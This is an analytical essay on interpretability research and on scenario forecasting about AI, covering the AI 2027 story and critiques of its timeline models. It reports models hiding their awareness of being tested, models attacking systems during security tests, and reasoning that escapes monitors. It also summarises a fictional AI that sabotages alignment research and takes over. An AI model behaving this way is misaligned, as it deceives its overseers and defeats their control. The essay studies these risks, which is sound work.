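In April 2025, Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* called for tools that could, by 2027, reliably detect most problems in a model. The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways of checking that a superintelligence is safe.

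One difficulty is that researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed one, so a negative result is less conclusive than a positive one. Nanda still thought interpretability worth funding, as one of several imperfect checks that fail in different ways. For example, if behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models, even an interpretability tool that catches only half of those would reduce the share missed to 5%.

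*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially when they are looking for deception. The success of linear probes counts against this view, since a probe reads a model's internals. It fits better with the narrower criticism that researchers had spent too much effort on complicated tools before checking whether simple ones would work.

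DeepMind's team largely accepted that criticism. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure whether their methods helped. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. Steering (adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations) had worked better there than more complex methods. According to a summary of an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

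Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that version in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each test gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Opening a debugger may show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes to a model will break it, which would help if future AI is very different from today's.

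Gao pointed to progress on small problems. In 2022 researchers explained how a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to have simple internal connections, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao hopes to work up to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use the lessons from that to tackle GPT-2.

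Gao acknowledged how far interpretability still had to go. One demanding test replaces a feature's real activity with the activity predicted by its written explanation, then checks whether the model still works as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding that researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones to measure progress.

A commenter objected that humans can't fully understand AI systems because the systems absorb so much detail about the world. Even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. Another commenter agreed with Gao because pragmatic tools have a built-in limit: using their warnings makes models more likely to evade detection. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the underlying cause instead.

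In 2026, researchers built a tool that neither camp's plan had centred on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. If the second copy rebuilds them accurately, the description must contain much of the information in the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such evidence could help people interpret low cheating rates like those Gray Swan found.

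Because the descriptions are easy to read, people can easily trust them too much. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so the researchers checked their findings about Claude by other methods. They also report that the descriptions became more informative during training, and that AI agents given them did better than other agents at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

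Some results also suggested that networks might be easier to read than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes how Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations and increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Goodfire concluded that individual neurons are fairly clear. But testingthewaters points out that people turned to interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A small average increase in error on ordinary text doesn't rule out a large one in the rare situations that matter most.

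On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed course. The team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working better.

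Lindsey also gave reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of the old goal. Developers needed to know why models had attacked real systems during security tests, and interpretability is a natural way to study what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even an imperfect reading of the activations becomes more valuable as written reasoning reveals less.

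Anthropic now runs monitors built from text-based tools on models in use, although Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With 2027 less than a month away, this falls short of what Amodei called for and is close to the supporting role Nanda recommended.

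## Writing the path into the argument, 2021 to 2026

Arguments about full interpretability assume a finished tool, but at the end of 2026 developers have partial ones. A writer can avoid this mismatch by starting from the present and working out how each year leads to the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried this in August 2021 in *What 2026 looks like*.

### One year at a time

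Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as though it had happened, and asked what would follow in 2023. He continued year by year to 2026. He noted that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. He sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he could not think of a better one.

In Asterisk's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo grades the essay and explains how he derived its technical steps. Language models in 2021 could predict text, and the obvious next step was to train them to write useful text, which would produce chatbots. A chatbot could then write notes to itself before answering, and search the web. After that, several models could share a job and check one another's work. In the essay, useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

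*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The fully correct share was lower for predictions further ahead, falling from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that it did so in late 2022. He also expected companies to build new chip factories sooner than they did. His biggest miss was predicting a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into rival territories, each with its own software and censorship. He now thinks that prediction was probably wrong. He also thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used programming,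 mathematics and web research instead, though agents still arrived roughly when he expected.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues applied the same method to a much more dramatic story in *AI 2027* (2025). They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

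In the story, an imaginary American company called OpenBrain builds AI that is good at programming and uses it to speed up its own research. By early 2027 the AI can do nearly all of the company's coding, so China steals it. China is now only a few months behind, which makes slowing down look dangerous. The AI keeps improving itself and reaches superintelligence within about a year. Meanwhile OpenBrain's staff find signs that it is sabotaging alignment research. Somebody leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control.

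Each step gives a reason for the next, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can say which step fails. That is hard to do with an argument that starts by assuming the superintelligence already exists.

The next table compares some of the predictions with what happened. The figures for 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The later figures come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026).

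| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China brings its AI laboratories together | By mid-2026 | They still compete |

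In February 2026 the authors estimated that progress on their measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story, so a year of the story took about 18 months. Todd reports a later estimate of 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had mostly expected slower progress.

This record is good evidence about the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the scenario. Suppose one person expects rapid progress followed by a takeover, and another expects equally rapid progress followed by a safe levelling-off. Both predicted the events of 2026 equally well, so those events are no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. They are evidence only against forecasts of slow progress.

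The later steps also differ in kind from the earlier ones. Nardo observes that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly came true, that his political and cultural ones mostly did not, and that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI. Political decisions, such as a committee's vote, cannot be predicted by extrapolating from past progress. Kokotajlo adds that the 2021 essay had to get a few technical transitions right, from text predictors to agents, while *AI 2027* has more of them, including entirely new AI designs and AI that improves itself.

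### Staying within the safety range

It is possible to include the path in an argument without predicting a particular one. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, compares two levels of AI capability for each developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends to the most powerful AI that it could build and deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier within the range, and three factors determine whether it can:

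- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation shows the developer where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where its next model is likely to fall.
- Capability restraint is the ability to stop or change direction when the next model would fall outside the range.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that safely melts the slime and a weak torch for finding it, and they can stand still until the way is clear. A better lamp does not protect explorers who cannot see the slime or cannot stop walking.

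The events of 2026 fit these categories fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute's outdated judgement about internet access was a failure of risk evaluation, and Anthropic's six-week delay was a small act of capability restraint. The analysis is harder with several developers, because each has its own frontier and range. One reckless company can cause a disaster, and fear of falling behind it can push the others to take more risks.

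Unlike Christiano, who looked for methods that would work however AI turned out, Carlsmith wants to improve the odds across many possible versions of the problem. If people prepared for a world in which anyone could turn an old phone into a hostile superintelligence, for example, they might support a very coercive world government.

Carlsmith also discusses waystations, which are milestones on the way to safe superintelligence or to a decision to do without it. Examples include a global pause and AI that can do alignment research. Anyone who proposes a waystation still has to explain what to do after reaching it, and ideally why the remaining steps would be easier from there.

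Whole brain emulation is a waystation too. An argument that assumes it starts with a copied brain already running. For Carlsmith, the first question is what AI companies do while scientists are still learning to copy brains. Emulation may take a long time, so he thinks a pause could well be necessary. If, to use invented numbers, emulation takes 20 years and a global pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the pause has only a 36% chance of lasting long enough.

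Carlsmith mentions that a narrow scientific AI might help people reach emulation. If it cut the wait to five years, the pause would have a 77% chance of lasting. But an AI that could save 15 years of neuroscience would itself have to be within somebody's safety range. The plan would then depend on safety progress that emulation was supposed to help provide.

Risk evaluation would be difficult as well, because scientists would need a way to check that a copy still had the original person's motives, perhaps after it had run at many times human speed. They would also have to watch whether their research was helping others to build the brain-like AI that Bostrom feared. Once the copies existed, they would still have to solve alignment or help everyone to live without superintelligence, probably while the pause continued. A complete plan would have to address these problems, which Carlsmith's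 framework cannot resolve.

### The price of detail

A detailed path is less likely to be right than a vague one, because the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break this rule because an added detail can make a story feel more typical of the world.

*Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran in July 1982 with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.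 The invasion probably made the break in relations easier to imagine. A well-written AI scenario can affect readers in the same way, for example when the theft of a model makes the race that follows seem natural.

The chances of successive steps multiply, so a story of eight steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has only about a 17% chance of coming true in full. The same would apply to the history Fogel was asked to trace from 1830.

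*Burdensome Details* urges futurists to justify every detail separately. Someone who predicts an arms race with China, for instance, should be able to explain how they know it will be China. Kokotajlo accepts the general point and told Asterisk that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, his co-author Eli Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals in their story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

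But 17% is the chance of the exact story, and its ending could come about in other ways. Agents, for example, arrived without the help of Diplomacy. Suppose that whenever one of the eight steps fails, there is a 50% chance that something else leads to the same place. The chance of getting past each step is then 90%, and the chance of reaching the ending rises to 43%. Assuming that a technology already exists doesn't avoid this multiplication. The steps needed to reach it are just as uncertain when a writer leaves them out, and the reader can no longer see how many there are.

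Lifland points out the opposite error, which is always picking the most likely outcome. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who does this will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some events that are individually unlikely, and critics can easily single them out.

### An infinite answer after 45 months

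titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the calculations published with the scenario. One of them extended a trend measured by METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI succeeds at it less than 80% of the time. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to a curve that started at 15 minutes and doubled after 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The time needed for all future doublings is then:

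4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the length of task AI can do doubles infinitely many times within 45 months, so AI can then do tasks of any length. Even an AI that started with tasks of only a nanosecond would reach that point on the same day. When one reader changed the starting point in the full simulation to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal, a computational physicist, thought the forecasters had given very little evidence for choosing this curve.

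The forecasters corrected several errors that titotal and another critic had found. On Lifland's assumptions, the corrections moved the model's median date for superhuman programming from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters defended the curve's general shape by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on the length of task it could do, so the trend has to reach infinity at some point. That is a reasonable argument for some such curve, but it doesn't support the 10% figure, which largely determines the date. They also argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

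Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that forecasting from METR's measurements has "huge weaknesses". They have added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo's expectations have moved both earlier and later. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for when coding will be automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

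Lifland told AXRP that the timeline forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning and that the story wasn't derived from them. Moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so its dates changed little. The errors in the model therefore don't refute the story, but readers who believed in 2027 because of the graphs had less reason to believe it than they thought.

### Could a scenario help to cause a race?

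A published scenario might change the events it describes, as a forecast of a bank run can. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks. Officials in Washington and Beijing who read that China will be only months behind may decide to hurry. Even the hopeful ending could encourage this, because OpenBrain can slow down only while its lead lasts, and a reader could easily conclude that the lead should be bigger.

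Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but they cannot control whether governments treat it as a reason to race. It may also discourage racing, since the winning side in the story dies with everyone else. There is little evidence about which effect is larger. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Before it was published, Lifland had described it as a scenario in which the American government acts as the authors hope it will. If readers do treat scenarios as scripts, a scenario like that is safer to publish than one about a race.

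### One path among many

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. One scenario is little evidence of how likely its ending is, and its authors offered prizes for others. Lifland was disappointed by how little good work of this kind followed. When only one scenario is widely known, people tend to treat it as the forecast.

A single scenario can still show its writers what they have overlooked. In 2021, Kokotajlo had to decide what chatbots would say about their own feelings, a question he had not thought to ask until his story reached it. The *AI 2027* team learned something more important when they tried to write a better ending, in which people slowed down for long enough to solve alignment even if it proved hard. They could not find a realistic series of political events that led there. In the ending they published, a few months turn out to be enough, which they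 regard as partly luck. If they had simply assumed a long pause, they would not have discovered that they did not know how to get one.
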